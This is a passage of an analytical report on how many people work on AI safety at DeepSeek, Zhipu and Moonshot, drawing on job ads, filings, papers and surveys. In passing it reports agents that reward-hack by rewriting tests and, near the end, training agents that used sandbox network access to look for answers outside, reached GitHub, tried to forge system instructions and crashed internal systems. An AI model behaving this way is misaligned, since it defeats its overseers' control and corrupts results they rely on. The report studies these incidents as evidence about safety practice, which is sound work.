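The rows don't form a trend. The counts of 52 openings in February 2025 and 17 in March 2026 come from different sites, so the difference doesn't show that hiring collapsed. The company's own listings have also moved. The Strategist's links to the June ads lead to the recruitment platform MokaHR, at an address that contains the name of High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, whereas the December ads were on DeepSeek's own site. A researcher who kept checking the old address could mistake the move for a hiring freeze.

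The staff numbers are also estimates, though they roughly agree. Global Times puts DeepSeek's core team at about 150 in early 2025 and, citing Jiemian, its total staff at more than 300 by the release of its V4 model in 2026. The Strategist reports fewer than 200 staff in February 2025 and around 100 more by July 2026. The 52 openings come from Huanqiu's *实习生月薪过万*, which also puts the team at about 150. If DeepSeek then added about 150 people, the number of openings visible on one day in February 2025 was only about a third of the number of hires that followed.

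Long Yue calculated that the 150 September jobs equalled a third to a half of DeepSeek's staff. Hiring on this scale can reduce the share of staff who work on safety even if no one leaves. For example, ten safety staff in a company of 300 would fall from 3.3% of the total to 2.2% if the company filled 150 engineering jobs.

### Safety work under other titles

*China's DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI* (Liu, 2026) lists the seven areas of the June hiring drive: full-stack development and algorithms, core AI systems, operations and maintenance, product, model data strategy, deep learning research, and corporate functions. Safety is not among them. However, deep learning research could include a safety researcher, and corporate functions could include a compliance officer, so the individual jobs are better evidence of safety staffing than the area names.

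Press reports and The Strategist's analysis name about half of the 33 jobs, none of them in safety. *DeepSeek on hiring spree* (Xu, 2026) mentions engineers for servers, pre-training data and computing clusters, and product managers for data in medicine, law and foreign languages. Wallstreetcn's *DeepSeek发布招聘广告* adds jobs in search, agent infrastructure and app development, and the Beijing News adds human resources and administration. If exactly one of the 33 jobs were in safety and reporters had picked which jobs to mention at random, they would have had about an even chance of leaving it out.

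Reporters don't pick job ads at random. A safety role at DeepSeek would have been unusual enough to mention, especially for The Strategist, which was looking for the ads' security implications. An unreported safety job is therefore less likely than even odds, but how much less is a matter of judgment.

Some of DeepSeek's job titles could mislead a keyword search for safety staff. It advertised for a "Frontier研究员" (frontier researcher) to work on continual learning, self-evolution and new paradigms, so a search for "frontier" meant to find people who study severe risks would find a job making models that improve themselves. The job fits a plan that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, described to investors in May, according to ITHome's *梁文锋加快布局物理 AI，DeepSeek 被曝小规模招聘具身智能人才* (2026). He expected to move from language models to step-by-step reasoning, then agents, continual learning, self-iteration and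 finally AI with a physical body. DeepSeek has advertised for people to work on agents, continual learning and self-iteration, but no account of its ads mentions anyone to study what could go wrong at those stages.

The September ads could also mislead a keyword search for content-safety jobs. One likely search term is 风控 (risk control), and Long's summary of the engineers DeepSeek wanted includes "风控意识" (risk-control awareness). Here it means that engineers who write software with AI agents should treat the agents' output with caution, notice when it goes wrong and step in. That is human oversight of AI, but every engineer is supposed to do it as part of ordinary programming.

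Other jobs may involve safety work that their titles don't mention. DeepSeek asked its search engineers to handle different languages, regions and "content ecosystems". The Strategist infers that answers would vary with local norms and laws, and that in authoritarian countries this could mean blocking information that contradicts the political line. If so, DeepSeek's search team does part of its content-safety work. But this is a lot to infer from one line of an ad, which could also refer to the different websites that people use in different countries. The medical data managers may also do safety work, since their choice of training data affects whether a model gives dangerous medical advice.

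Some of DeepSeek's hiring doesn't appear in its job ads. ITHome reports that headhunters were looking for specialists in embodied AI (AI that controls a physical body) for DeepSeek from mid-November, while the company's application site listed no such job. DeepSeek could recruit experienced safety researchers the same way, and it would have little reason to advertise if it wanted only one or two.

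### Agent evaluation: safety or capability

Whether evaluating an agent is safety work depends on what counts as a failure. Suppose an agent has to make slides from a folder of documents, and it opens a colleague's private files to find a missing figure. Someone evaluating its capability would score the slides, while someone evaluating its safety would mark it down for opening the files, however good the slides were. One person can do both, and both can appear in a job ad as "evaluation" (评测).

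The two agent teams that were recruiting in December had jobs of this kind. According to ITHome's *DeepSeek 招聘新岗位，加码 AI 智能体开发*, the new staff would find weak points in the agents' abilities, build evaluation systems and produce high-quality data. DeepSeek wanted people with a strong sense of how to present information for the office agent, and people who could define typical tasks and the standards for judging them for the other. TechNode's *DeepSeek recruits for office and computer-use AI agent teams* (2026) describes the same duties. The work has some value for safety, because a reliable agent is less likely to do damage by accident. But neither article mentions permissions, misuse or harm, so these are best counted as capability jobs.

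The June posting for a "Code Agent Data Engineer", which includes a "Cybersecurity Special Project", is harder to classify because these engineers also design tasks that evaluate the model in complex, realistic scenarios. The Strategist reports that DeepSeek wanted people with "an attacker's perspective" who could find ways to attack real products, large codebases and the environments agents work in. It preferred people who had worked on finding vulnerabilities automatically.

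This arguably counts as safety work. A lab that wants to know whether its model could carry out a serious cyberattack needs realistic tests, designed by people who know how to attack systems. Finding weaknesses in agents' environments could also show DeepSeek how a criminal might hijack one of its agents.

But the same engineers train the agents to find vulnerabilities, and a lab that measures a skill while training it is usually trying to improve it. A high score on a safety evaluation has consequences, such as a delayed release or limits on who can use the model. The ad mentions none, and The Strategist found no explanation of the project's purpose. DeepSeek also most likely wants to catch up with Anthropic. The Strategist cites a report in The Information that shock inside DeepSeek at the April release of Mythos, Anthropic's model that can find and exploit software flaws, prompted the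 company's first funding round. The job therefore shouldn't be counted as a safety role, though the people in it could do safety testing if DeepSeek asked them to.

DeepSeek releases models for use abroad, so the proposed export ban that preceded Alibaba's cuts to its models' offensive cyber abilities could apply to DeepSeek too. To comply, DeepSeek would have to measure its own models' offensive abilities, and the engineers on the special project would be an obvious choice for the work.

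DeepSeek was also hiring for "安全" in December. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek扩大AI代理团队招聘* lists the required skills as exploiting vulnerabilities, finding them automatically, auditing code and tracing attacks to their source. Newmoney's *Από τα οικονομικά μοντέλα AI στους ψηφιακούς «εργαζομένους»*, a Greek version of the Bloomberg story behind these reports, translates the field as cybersecurity, which fits those skills. Tracing attacks is work for defenders, so some of the new staff may protect DeepSeek's own systems. Others may join the special project, since the remaining skills closely match the June ad. Neither group would be safety staff, but someone who saw only "安全" in a headline could easily think DeepSeek had begun to build a safety team.

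### Safety work in DeepSeek's publications

DeepSeek has done some safety work without any visible safety hiring. It published safety material with its R1 paper in Nature in 2025. But journal reviewers can ask for such material, so a single publication doesn't show that DeepSeek had anyone whose main job was safety.

DeepSeek's record on later models looks uneven. When V3.2 came out, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that the company did not appear to have done any safety testing before release. The newsletter was judging from outside, and DeepSeek could have tested the model without publishing the results. Still, a lab with a permanent safety team would have good reason to publish safety results with every major model. One would expect gaps in the record if engineers did safety work only when a specific need arose.

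The clearest example of safety work by people with other titles concerns reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing its task as intended. For example, an agent rewarded whenever a program passes its tests may learn to rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking by agents in the same October newsletter as ByteDance's new department.

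Reducing reward hacking is alignment in the full sense, because the developer wanted a working program and the agent learned to do something else. It is also in DeepSeek's commercial interest, since customers won't pay for an agent that fakes its results, and training on faked successes wastes computing power. The people who do this work probably train the agents, under titles such as March's "Agent Deep Learning Algorithm Researcher". Some may be evaluators, who are well placed to notice faked results, and a search for ads for safety roles would miss both groups.

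Infrastructure engineers may also do safety-relevant work. Long writes that the V4 technical report was the first to describe DSec, the computing platform DeepSeek built to run its agents. In September, DeepSeek was hiring people to rework every level of DSec, from the operating system through virtual machines (simulated computers that run inside real ones) to networks and storage, citing reliability and efficiency. But virtual machines and network controls also keep agents from reaching systems they should not touch, so DeepSeek's protection against an escaping agent depends partly on these engineers. As at Alibaba, a search for safety job ads would miss this work, because DeepSeek advertised it as back-end engineering.

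The contributor lists in DeepSeek's papers could show more than its job ads, because they name people who already work there. But a person's name on a list doesn't show what their job is, as with the 43 contributors to Alibaba's Qwen3Guard report. Comparing the names on the Nature safety material, the work on reward hacking and any safety testing of V4 would help. If the same four or five people worked on all three, DeepSeek would have a safety team in practice. If the names changed each time, safety would look more like a task assigned to whoever was available.

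This test works only if DeepSeek credits people for particular pieces of work. The company had fewer than 200 people in early 2025, so most of its technical staff could be listed on every major paper, and the same names would then recur whether or not it had a safety team.

### Missing ads in a company of a few hundred

The lack of ads for safety roles proves little about whether anyone does the work. DeepSeek offers a chatbot to the public in China, so somebody has to keep its answers within the country's content rules. Yet none of the jobs named in the coverage is for a content reviewer or a content-safety engineer. DeepSeek may use contractors, rely on staff at High-Flyer, or leave the work to its product and legal teams. Since even this legally required work is missing from the jobs named, a two-person team testing the model for dangerous knowledge could easily be missing too.

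A small company can also do safety work without employing anyone who works mainly on safety. Suppose 30 of DeepSeek's 300 employees each spent a tenth of their time on safety. Together they would do as much safety work as three full-time people, or 1% of the staff. When one of them left, DeepSeek would advertise for a post-training researcher or an agent engineer, just as it would if nobody there did any safety work.

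The June drive is better evidence about DeepSeek's structure because a company that wants to at least double every department should be advertising in all of them. A safety department of even five people would have needed about five more, so at least one of the 33 kinds of job should have been for safety. None of the seven areas is safety and none of the jobs named in the reports is a safety job, so DeepSeek probably had no separate safety department in June. Epoch AI's 47 postings couldn't have shown this even if someone had sorted them, because an ordinary snapshot can easily miss a small team with no vacancies. However, "every department" may have been a recruiter's exaggeration, and about half of the jobs remain unnamed.

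There is no sign that DeepSeek created a safety department later in the year either. Its hiring drives in September and December were for engineers and agent teams, and the small-scale hiring that the press uncovered was for embodied AI. It could have afforded a safety department, since ITHome puts its two funding rounds at more than 150 billion yuan in total. ByteDance, by contrast, advertised its new safety department around the world. DeepSeek may prefer to keep safety within its research and engineering teams, as it apparently does with reward hacking, or it may regard the risks as less urgent than building agents, and the ads are consistent with both explanations.

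## Zhipu and Moonshot: two start-ups with different disclosure

Zhipu and Moonshot are both start-ups that mainly build language models, but Zhipu has to publish far more about itself because it joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and must report its finances and number of employees. Moonshot is private and doesn't have to report either. Outsiders therefore know a fair amount about Zhipu's safety committees, rules and tests, and very little about Moonshot's. They don't know how many people do safety work at either company.

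### Zhipu's headcount

Zhipu has published inconsistent headcounts. Its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* gives 1,094 permanent employees at the end of 2025. In its first environmental, social and governance (ESG) report, Zhipu (2026) breaks down its staff on the same date by gender, rank, education, age and region, and every breakdown adds up to 937. The company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives 981 for the end of June 2026. Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026) reports that the workforce shrank from about 1,000 to about 800 by the middle of 2025, when the company's own figure was 883.

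| Date | Staff | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the cuts of 2025 | about 1,000 | Caixin Global |
| Mid-2025 | about 800 | Caixin Global |
| June 30, 2025 | 883 | interim results |
| December 31, 2025 | 937 | breakdowns in the ESG report |
| December 31, 2025 | 1,094 | annual results |
| June 30, 2026 | 981 | interim results |

Zhipu's headcount either fell by 10% or grew by 5% in the first half of 2026, depending on which December figure is right. A footnote in the ESG report suggests that 1,094 was the total number of people employed over the whole year, but that is too low if the 445 departures it reports for 2025 were all permanent staff. In that case, at least 1,382 people worked there at some point in the year.

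The disagreement over headcount makes little difference to the estimated share of safety staff, since ten safety staff would be 0.9% of 1,094 and 1.1% of 937. Outsiders lack the actual number of safety staff, which none of the three documents gives. The ESG report follows the exchange's reporting code, which covers staff by gender, employment type, age and region, but not by function. Hong Kong prospectuses usually break staff down by function, but into broad groups such as research, sales and administration that wouldn't show safety staff separately.

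Zhipu's accounts don't show the size of its safety staff either. The company spent 482.1 million yuan on pay in the first half of 2026, or about 490,000 yuan per employee. At that rate, ten safety researchers would have cost about 4.9 million yuan, or 0.2% of the 2.13 billion yuan Zhipu spent on research and development, so doubling or abolishing such a team would not visibly change its results.

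Two of the ESG breakdowns do give indirect clues. Only one of the 937 employees worked outside mainland China, so searching LinkedIn profiles, the main method behind the best-known estimate for American labs, would find almost nobody. Only 47 employees had a junior-college education or less. Companies in China often hire people with these qualifications to review content, so Zhipu probably doesn't employ many reviewers itself, though it may use contractors, and some reviewers have degrees.

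### Safety work in Zhipu's reports

The ESG report describes several bodies that deal with *anquan*. A science and technology ethics committee reviews model development, sets rules for it and oversees it from start to finish. Another committee covers security, compliance and technical support, and has working groups on data security, information security and personal information. There is also a data security team. Zhipu doesn't name the members of these bodies or say how large they are.

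The second committee's structure suggests that its members have other jobs. Its chart shows "compliance members" (合規委員) and "business members" (業務委員), and the committee works through contacts in the business units. In 2025 Zhipu ran three courses on data security and privacy, at least two of them for these contacts. It counted 32 attendances in total, or about 11 per course, which may be roughly the number of contacts. The attendance count is the closest thing to a staff number in the report's account of safety and security, and it concerns data protection.

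Zhipu also "formed an adversarial blue army to run attack-and-defence tests" (組建對抗藍軍開展攻防測試). In Chinese military exercises the blue side plays the enemy, so this is probably what an English-speaking lab would call a red team. A search of Zhipu's documents or ads for only 红队, the usual Chinese word for a red team, would miss it.

The table sorts the work that Zhipu describes in the ESG report and the interim results into the four kinds of safety work.

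| Kind of work | What Zhipu describes | Who does it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content safety | a blocklist of more than 500,000 sensitive words, automatic checks on everything, human review of the most important cases | unnamed reviewers, perhaps contractors |
| Alignment | RLHF to make output "符合人類價值觀" (fit human values), reducing reward hacking | data labellers and probably the staff who train the models |
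| Frontier safety | red-teaming before the release of a model's weights, outside tests of high-risk abilities, restricted access to the most sensitive ones | outside security teams and unnamed staff |
| Information security | data protection, phishing drills, finding flaws in other people's software | the data security team, the second committee and partner firms |

These kinds of work overlap, because the labellers who prepare alignment data follow rules that fit China's "core socialist values" (社會主義核心價值觀) and so are also doing content safety. The label "red-team testing" is also misleading. Zhipu's interim results report that red-teaming and safety evaluations with several security teams since the launch of its GLM-5.2 model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, including operating systems and browsers. Finding and reporting these flaws in other people's software is useful, but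 it doesn't test whether GLM is safe.

The ESG report's chapters on ethics and security mention cyberattacks and rule out using Zhipu's technology in lethal autonomous weapons. They don't mention biological or chemical weapons, or losing control of a model. Almost everything in the frontier-safety row comes from the interim results, which Zhipu published on August 31, about five months after its board approved the ESG report. Either Zhipu began most of this work in those months, or it had already begun but didn't think the work was worth reporting.

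### Job ads at the two companies

No published analysis seems to name a safety ad at Zhipu or Moonshot, but nobody seems to have sorted either company's ads by kind of safety work, so outsiders can't rule them out. Epoch AI chose the ads it describes to show business strategy. For example, Zhipu was hiring people to sell to government institutions and state-owned companies, and had two robotics jobs in a new research unit called X-Lab. Moonshot was hiring people to buy computing power from cloud providers. Epoch AI found Zhipu ads in six of the eight product areas it used and Moonshot ads in three, so Zhipu seems to be the more varied business, and a safety job there may be easier to miss.

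Anyone sorting job postings could take search terms from Zhipu's own documents. Besides the general terms for safety work, it would make sense to look for 蓝军 (blue army), 伦理审查 (ethics review), 算法安全 (algorithm safety) and 舆情 (public opinion, which Zhipu monitors around the clock for complaints and incidents).

Zhipu's high turnover should help such a search. Zhipu reports a turnover rate of 28.64% for 2025, but 445 departures would be 47% of 937 staff. At those rates, a safety team of ten would lose three to five people a year. If vacancies arose at random and each stayed open for three months, a snapshot on a single day would have a 30% to 50% chance of showing no safety ads. Monthly snapshots for a year would very likely catch at least one, provided Zhipu advertised the jobs. It might not, because the first recruitment channel in its ESG report is internal referral (内部推薦), and it also encourages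 staff to move sideways within the company.

### Who would keep Zhipu's promises

Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to set thresholds for severe risks, to stop developing or deploying a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds, and to assign responsibilities and enough resources to meet these commitments. A signatory could show that it had kept the last promise, which concerns staffing, by publishing who was responsible and how many people they had. Zhipu hasn't done so in its filings or its ESG report, which fits what AI Frontiers found about the Chinese signatories in 2025.

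The ethics committee is the most likely of the bodies Zhipu describes to be responsible, because it reviews models before training and before launch. But a committee that meets to approve a model needs someone else to test it. The blue army could do this testing, although the ESG report describes its job as attacking the content filters, with the results used to update the blocklist.

The risk section of Zhipu's annual results lists 12 risks, including competition, dependence on suppliers of computing power and a "limited track record" in selling its products. None of them concerns a model that helps someone do serious harm. The closest is the prospect of stricter regulation. The list isn't exhaustive, and the section refers readers to the prospectus for more, but Zhipu would probably have included misuse if its management thought it was one of the main risks.

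Five months later, on August 14, 2026, Zhipu warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that Zhipu carried out the evaluation with vetted security partners. The article calls Zhipu's guardrails temporary, unlike those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting flaws. Concordia AI covered the staged release in its newsletter of September 10.

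Zhipu says in its interim results that, before publishing the weights, it ran red-team tests with "top domestic security teams" and automated attempts to get around the model's safeguards. It says it used the new examples to strengthen its review system and invited professional teams to assess the model's high-risk abilities. It also says that only verified security researchers and institutions can use the most sensitive abilities. None of the accounts names a person or team at Zhipu.

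Zhipu presents its use of outsiders as a strength and claims in its announcement that they, rather than the company, judge the balance between releasing abilities and reducing risks. Outside testers are an advantage, since they have less reason than Zhipu's staff to pass a model that is ready to sell. But they make safety staffing harder to measure, because they wouldn't appear on Zhipu's payroll or in its job ads. The more testing Zhipu hands to partners, the less its own headcount shows about how much testing happens.

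Zhipu plans what it calls "Fully Self Training", in which each GLM model builds the training environments for the next one, and it already uses GLM-5.3 to help optimise the software that runs its models. It also promises that people will still have the final say in assessing the models' abilities and risks, and that outside institutions will evaluate the models independently. Keeping this promise would need staff who can keep up with models that develop faster as the company automates more of its research, which is close to the worry about loss of control. Zhipu doesn't identify the people who would make these assessments.

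### How many people a staged release takes

The delay shows that somebody at Zhipu or its partners worked on a severe risk, but not how many people did so or whether they will do it again.

If Zhipu assigned three people to the two weeks of testing, the work would total 30 working days. Even 30 people would total only 300 days, or about 1.2 years of full-time work for one person, based on the 248-day working year in Zhipu's ESG report. The delay alone therefore doesn't require a permanent team, though the true total is probably higher because Zhipu describes its testing as sustained and traces some of it back to GLM-5.2.

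Someone also had to measure the model's hacking ability before the delay, and Zhipu had a commercial reason to do that anyway. In its interim results, Zhipu highlighted a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, and noted that this beat models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It sells cybersecurity work done by its models and describes this as the fastest-progressing of its new lines of business. The people who produced the score may therefore be capability staff whose results happened to raise an alarm, much like the engineers on DeepSeek's cybersecurity project.

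After the measurement, a manager had to decide to wait, engineers had to strengthen the controls, and somebody had to test them again. All of these people could have had other main jobs. A temporary safeguard also needs staff only temporarily. Once the weights are public, Zhipu can't check who uses them, and its access restrictions cover only the service it runs itself. If it had kept the weights closed, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, it would have needed people to vet applicants for as long as the model was on sale.

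Zhipu's move to its own online platform may create more lasting safety work than GLM-5.3 did. In 2025, most of its revenue came from models that customers ran on their own infrastructure, where the customers could watch for misuse. In the first half of 2026, 86.5% came from the platform, which had 7.4 million users by the end of August. Zhipu is responsible for watching for misuse there. It may do this almost entirely with software, since its headcount barely changed while its revenue grew fivefold. Zhipu says that in its daily research work, "AI performs the work, while people make the decisions". If that also applies to monitoring, a handful of people could be responsible for millions of users.

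### What outsiders know about Moonshot

Moonshot publishes no annual report, ESG report or list of risks, so the evidence on its safety staffing comes from its products and the press. Its models are powerful enough for that staffing to matter. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters and reports that it ranked third among models on the Vals Index, behind two of Anthropic's.

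In October, Moonshot limited what Kimi could do in cyberattacks. Concordia AI listed the change in its October 29 newsletter as "Kimi curbs cyber offense". Like Alibaba's cuts to its models' abilities, the change followed the government's proposed export ban. Nobody at Moonshot seems to have been publicly identified as responsible, and the company has no known safety team that could have done the work.

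How Moonshot made the change would suggest who did it. A company's product engineers or content-safety staff can filter requests on its own service, and its data team can leave material about attacks out of the training data. Training a finished model to refuse is alignment work. Keeping the weights private takes a decision by management and hardly any staff. If Moonshot goes on publishing Kimi's weights, a filter won't be enough, because people who run their own copies can leave it out. The limit would then have to be in the model itself, and the people who train Kimi probably put it there.

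Moonshot would also have needed someone who understands hacking. Finding a flaw to fix it takes much of the same skill as finding it to attack, and Moonshot wants Kimi to be good at programming. Limiting the model's offensive ability carelessly could make it worse at ordinary work, while limiting it too little might leave that ability almost intact. To avoid both problems, someone has to test the model on attacks, defence and normal programming tasks before and after the change. Moonshot could have hired a specialist, borrowed a security engineer from another team or paid an outside firm.

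The government's proposal makes it harder to infer from the change that Moonshot has a safety team. If Moonshot limited its model because its own researchers found a danger, it must have had researchers looking for dangers. But if it was responding to the proposed law, it may have needed only a lawyer to read the proposal and an engineer to act on it. The timing fits a response to the proposal better, although both explanations could be true, and a company with safety researchers would also respond to the law.

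Repeated precautions would be better evidence. Moonshot and Zhipu both release new models often (Zhipu went through six versions of GLM in about 11 months), and each new model needs fresh tests because new training can restore an ability that the company had removed. If Moonshot limits every Kimi model for the next year or two, and Zhipu delays releasing the weights each time GLM gets much better at hacking, this work will have become somebody's regular job at both companies, even if no job ad or filing mentions it.

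## Job and team signals compared with publications

An outsider can study a lab's publications instead of its job ads by counting its safety papers, reading the safety sections of its models' technical reports, and checking which authors repeatedly work on safety. A paper shows that somebody did the work, while a job ad shows only that the company wanted somebody to do it. But companies choose what to publish, so their papers may reflect their publishing policy more than their staff.

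### Counting safety papers

Concordia AI, which released the 2026 edition of its report *State of AI Safety in China* on July 14, keeps a database of Chinese papers on frontier safety. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* attributes roughly one in ten of those papers to the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which isn't one of the five companies. An earlier edition of the report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), counted nearly 15 technical papers a month over six months and credited a substantial portion of them to 11 research groups. The topics included making models forget dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for "power-seeking".

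These figures describe the country better than they describe any one company. The monthly rate has probably changed since 2024, but at 15 papers a month, a company with 1% of the total would publish about two a year, and one productive intern could add a third paper. A company could also put many people on safety and barely appear in a database of frontier safety papers. Such a database would probably leave out Alibaba's Qwen3Guard report, because most of that work is content safety.

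Nobody seems to have published a study of safety's share of research at the five Chinese companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimated that share for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its author collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. The author then used Gemini to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. A publication counted as safety research if its safety probability rounded up to one. The author fitted connected straight lines to each company's safety share over time.

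OpenAI's share was rising, Google DeepMind's was rising slightly, and Anthropic's was clearly falling. The author concluded that someone judging OpenAI and Anthropic only by their current output might rank them equally. But the differences between companies were uncertain, since even the 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did. OpenAI averaged about six posts a year (59 over about ten years), so one misclassified post would shift a typical year's share by about 17 percentage points.

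The author judged the measurement accurate but doubted its connection to what people care about. The author thought its biggest fault was that it counted every publication equally. OpenAI seems to have a higher bar for a blog post than Anthropic does, and listing a paper in an index is different from putting a post on a company's front page. The author suggested using preprints instead and weighting them by the number of authors.

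Readers of the study found other problems. One pointed out that the author's program had not searched the separate alignment site where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts, and the author agreed that this needed fixing. Another noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its chatbots, which lowers the share of its publications that are about safety. This reader's more basic objection was that labs publish little of their research on improving their best models, so nobody can work out from publications what fraction of that research is about safety.

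The safety share of a lab's publications can badly misrepresent its staffing. Suppose a lab finishes 20 safety papers and 80 capability papers a year and publishes all of them, for a safety share of 20%. It then decides that its capability research is too valuable to publish in full, and releases only ten of the 80 papers. The safety share rises to 67%, although the lab's staffing has not changed.

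Publications probably understate safety staffing at Chinese labs compared with American ones. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* reports that Chinese labs have open-sourced most of their advances in efficiency. If a Chinese lab publishes more of its capability work than an American lab with the same mix of staff, safety will make up a smaller share of its publications.

### Test results for particular models

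Technical reports are more closely tied to the products. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers, including all five companies, released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model for only 31 of them. Nine models had results published by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

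The news site Arab48 describes the method in more detail in *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). The 857 models comprised 741 product models and 116 research models. For each, the researchers recorded the release date, the licence and whether outsiders could download the weights. They then searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive finding about harmful output, ways around the safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. They didn't count general claims that a model had gone through safety training, and they didn't apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions.

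Counting each size and version as a separate release lowers the percentage. A developer that tests its flagship, publishes the result and then releases nine smaller versions scores 10%. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages, because they name and divide their releases differently. It also cautioned that finding no result doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. It gave no comparable figure for American developers, who have published safety reports for some of their major models but would probably also have a low percentage if every old and small model were counted.

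The 31 results came from nine companies over more than five years, an average of about three each, so one or two engineers per company could have produced them in between other work. But SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control together. Tests that broad require several kinds of expertise, so their absence is stronger evidence about frontier safety staffing than the 3.6% figure. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max after the cut-off and claimed that internal evaluations found no great increase in users' ability to do dangerous things, but this would count only if Alibaba published specific results.

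Much testing never reaches a technical report. According to Arab48, DeepSeek says in a public document that it carries out safety evaluations and attack tests, and that people review training data alongside automatic filters. Those statements don't give results for a named model or identify anyone involved. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, also runs safety assessments. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited companies to register for the first batch of 2026. A company that took part would need staff to deal with the testers, whether or not it published anything.

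Publications can also miss safeguards outside the model. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* found in DeepSeek's technical papers that users could get around its model's safeguards up to three times as often as those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek claimed to have solved this with a "risk control system". Such a system needs staff to build and run it, but they needn't write papers. The claim was hard to believe, though, because China Media Project researchers easily got instructions for making drugs and explosives from DeepSeek's own website.

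That statistic is also unflattering to the lab that published it, which makes it more believable than a boast. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville found more admissions in technical papers from 2026. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems in early tests because more capable agents "explore more aggressively". Zhipu and DeepSeek both reported agents that used the network access in their sandboxes (the closed environments where agents train) to look for answers outside. DeepSeek disclosed the most. After it had closed other routes, its model reached the code-sharing site GitHub. The model also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems.

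Colville warns against treating such papers as a reliable incident-reporting system, because the labs and the authorities above them decide what gets published. Published evidence can also disappear. Zhipu built a public ledger of security flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, then removed it, and now says it will publish future findings through state databases. A count of Zhipu's public safety output would have dropped after the removal, even if the same people were still finding flaws.

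### Authors as a staff list

Author lists are an imperfect way to count staff because authors aren't necessarily employees, though outsiders can check the names against other papers, profiles and conference pages. Interns and university partners also sign company papers, and a Peking University professor is an author on one of ByteDance's. ChinaTalk notes that China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes elsewhere is a network of people who already work at Tsinghua University, CAICT and other institutions, so one researcher could be listed under two or three institutions for the same work.

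A careful count of safety staff would start with several years of safety papers from one lab. It would exclude authors whose main affiliation is a university or whose footnote mentions an internship, and keep only those with at least two safety papers in a year and more safety papers than papers on other topics. The last condition matters because a senior manager may be listed as an author on every paper. Three of the ten core contributors to Qwen3Guard had much wider responsibilities.

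The overlap between two papers' author lists can also give a rough estimate of a team's size. Ecologists count fish the same way, by marking some, returning them to the lake, and checking what share of the next catch is marked. Suppose that, excluding interns and professors, one safety paper has 10 authors, another has 12, and six people are on both. Half of the second paper's authors were on the first, so the first paper probably included about half of the team, and the team has about 20 people (10 × 12 ÷ 6).

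Estimating a team's size from the overlap between two papers' author lists works only if every member of the team is equally likely to be on each paper. If the same leaders are listed on every paper, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. If two separate groups wrote the papers, the overlap is too small, and two shared authors would give an estimate of 60 people. At a small lab that credits most of its technical staff on every paper, the estimate covers the whole lab, so the method would probably fail at DeepSeek.

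People who write a company's safety papers don't necessarily work on its models, since all the experiments in a safety paper can be done on another company's models. An outsider could link them to a product only by finding their names among the contributors to its technical report. Counting authors also misses content reviewers, members of Zhipu's "blue army" and engineers who maintain filters, who may spend all their time on safety but have no reason to write papers.

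### Asking the companies

The simplest way to find out how many people work on safety is to ask the companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, surveys companies for its twice-yearly *AI Safety Index* (2026). The fourth edition, apparently the latest, came out in July 2026 and uses evidence up to June 3. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek were the three Chinese companies graded. The institute didn't assess ByteDance or Moonshot.

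The survey asks about safety staff more precisely than any other public source. It asks companies with teams that work primarily on technical safety research for each team's name, mission and approximate number of full-time technical staff. It tells them to count each person once, under their main team, and to distinguish immediate product safety from research into future problems.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer. It named one team, the "Safety Center", with "10+" technical staff. The team's mission is immediate product safety, including preventing users from getting around safeguards and building classifiers that detect unsafe content. None of the five companies seems to have given any other figure for existing safety staff, though ByteDance has announced a hiring target. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or areas of work in their answers but gave no numbers.

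Ten people would be about 1% of Zhipu's 981 employees in June 2026. That is a minimum, since "10+" could mean 11 or 30, and the count leaves out reviewers and compliance staff. Glass.ai's 3.4% estimate for American labs used a much looser definition, so the two figures aren't comparable. Zhipu's answer also suggests that it had no separate team for frontier safety in mid-2026. The question gave dangerous-capability testing and AI control as examples of research, but Zhipu described only product safety. Neither committee in Zhipu's ESG report is called the "Safety Center", so outsiders can't tell whether the blue army is part of that center.

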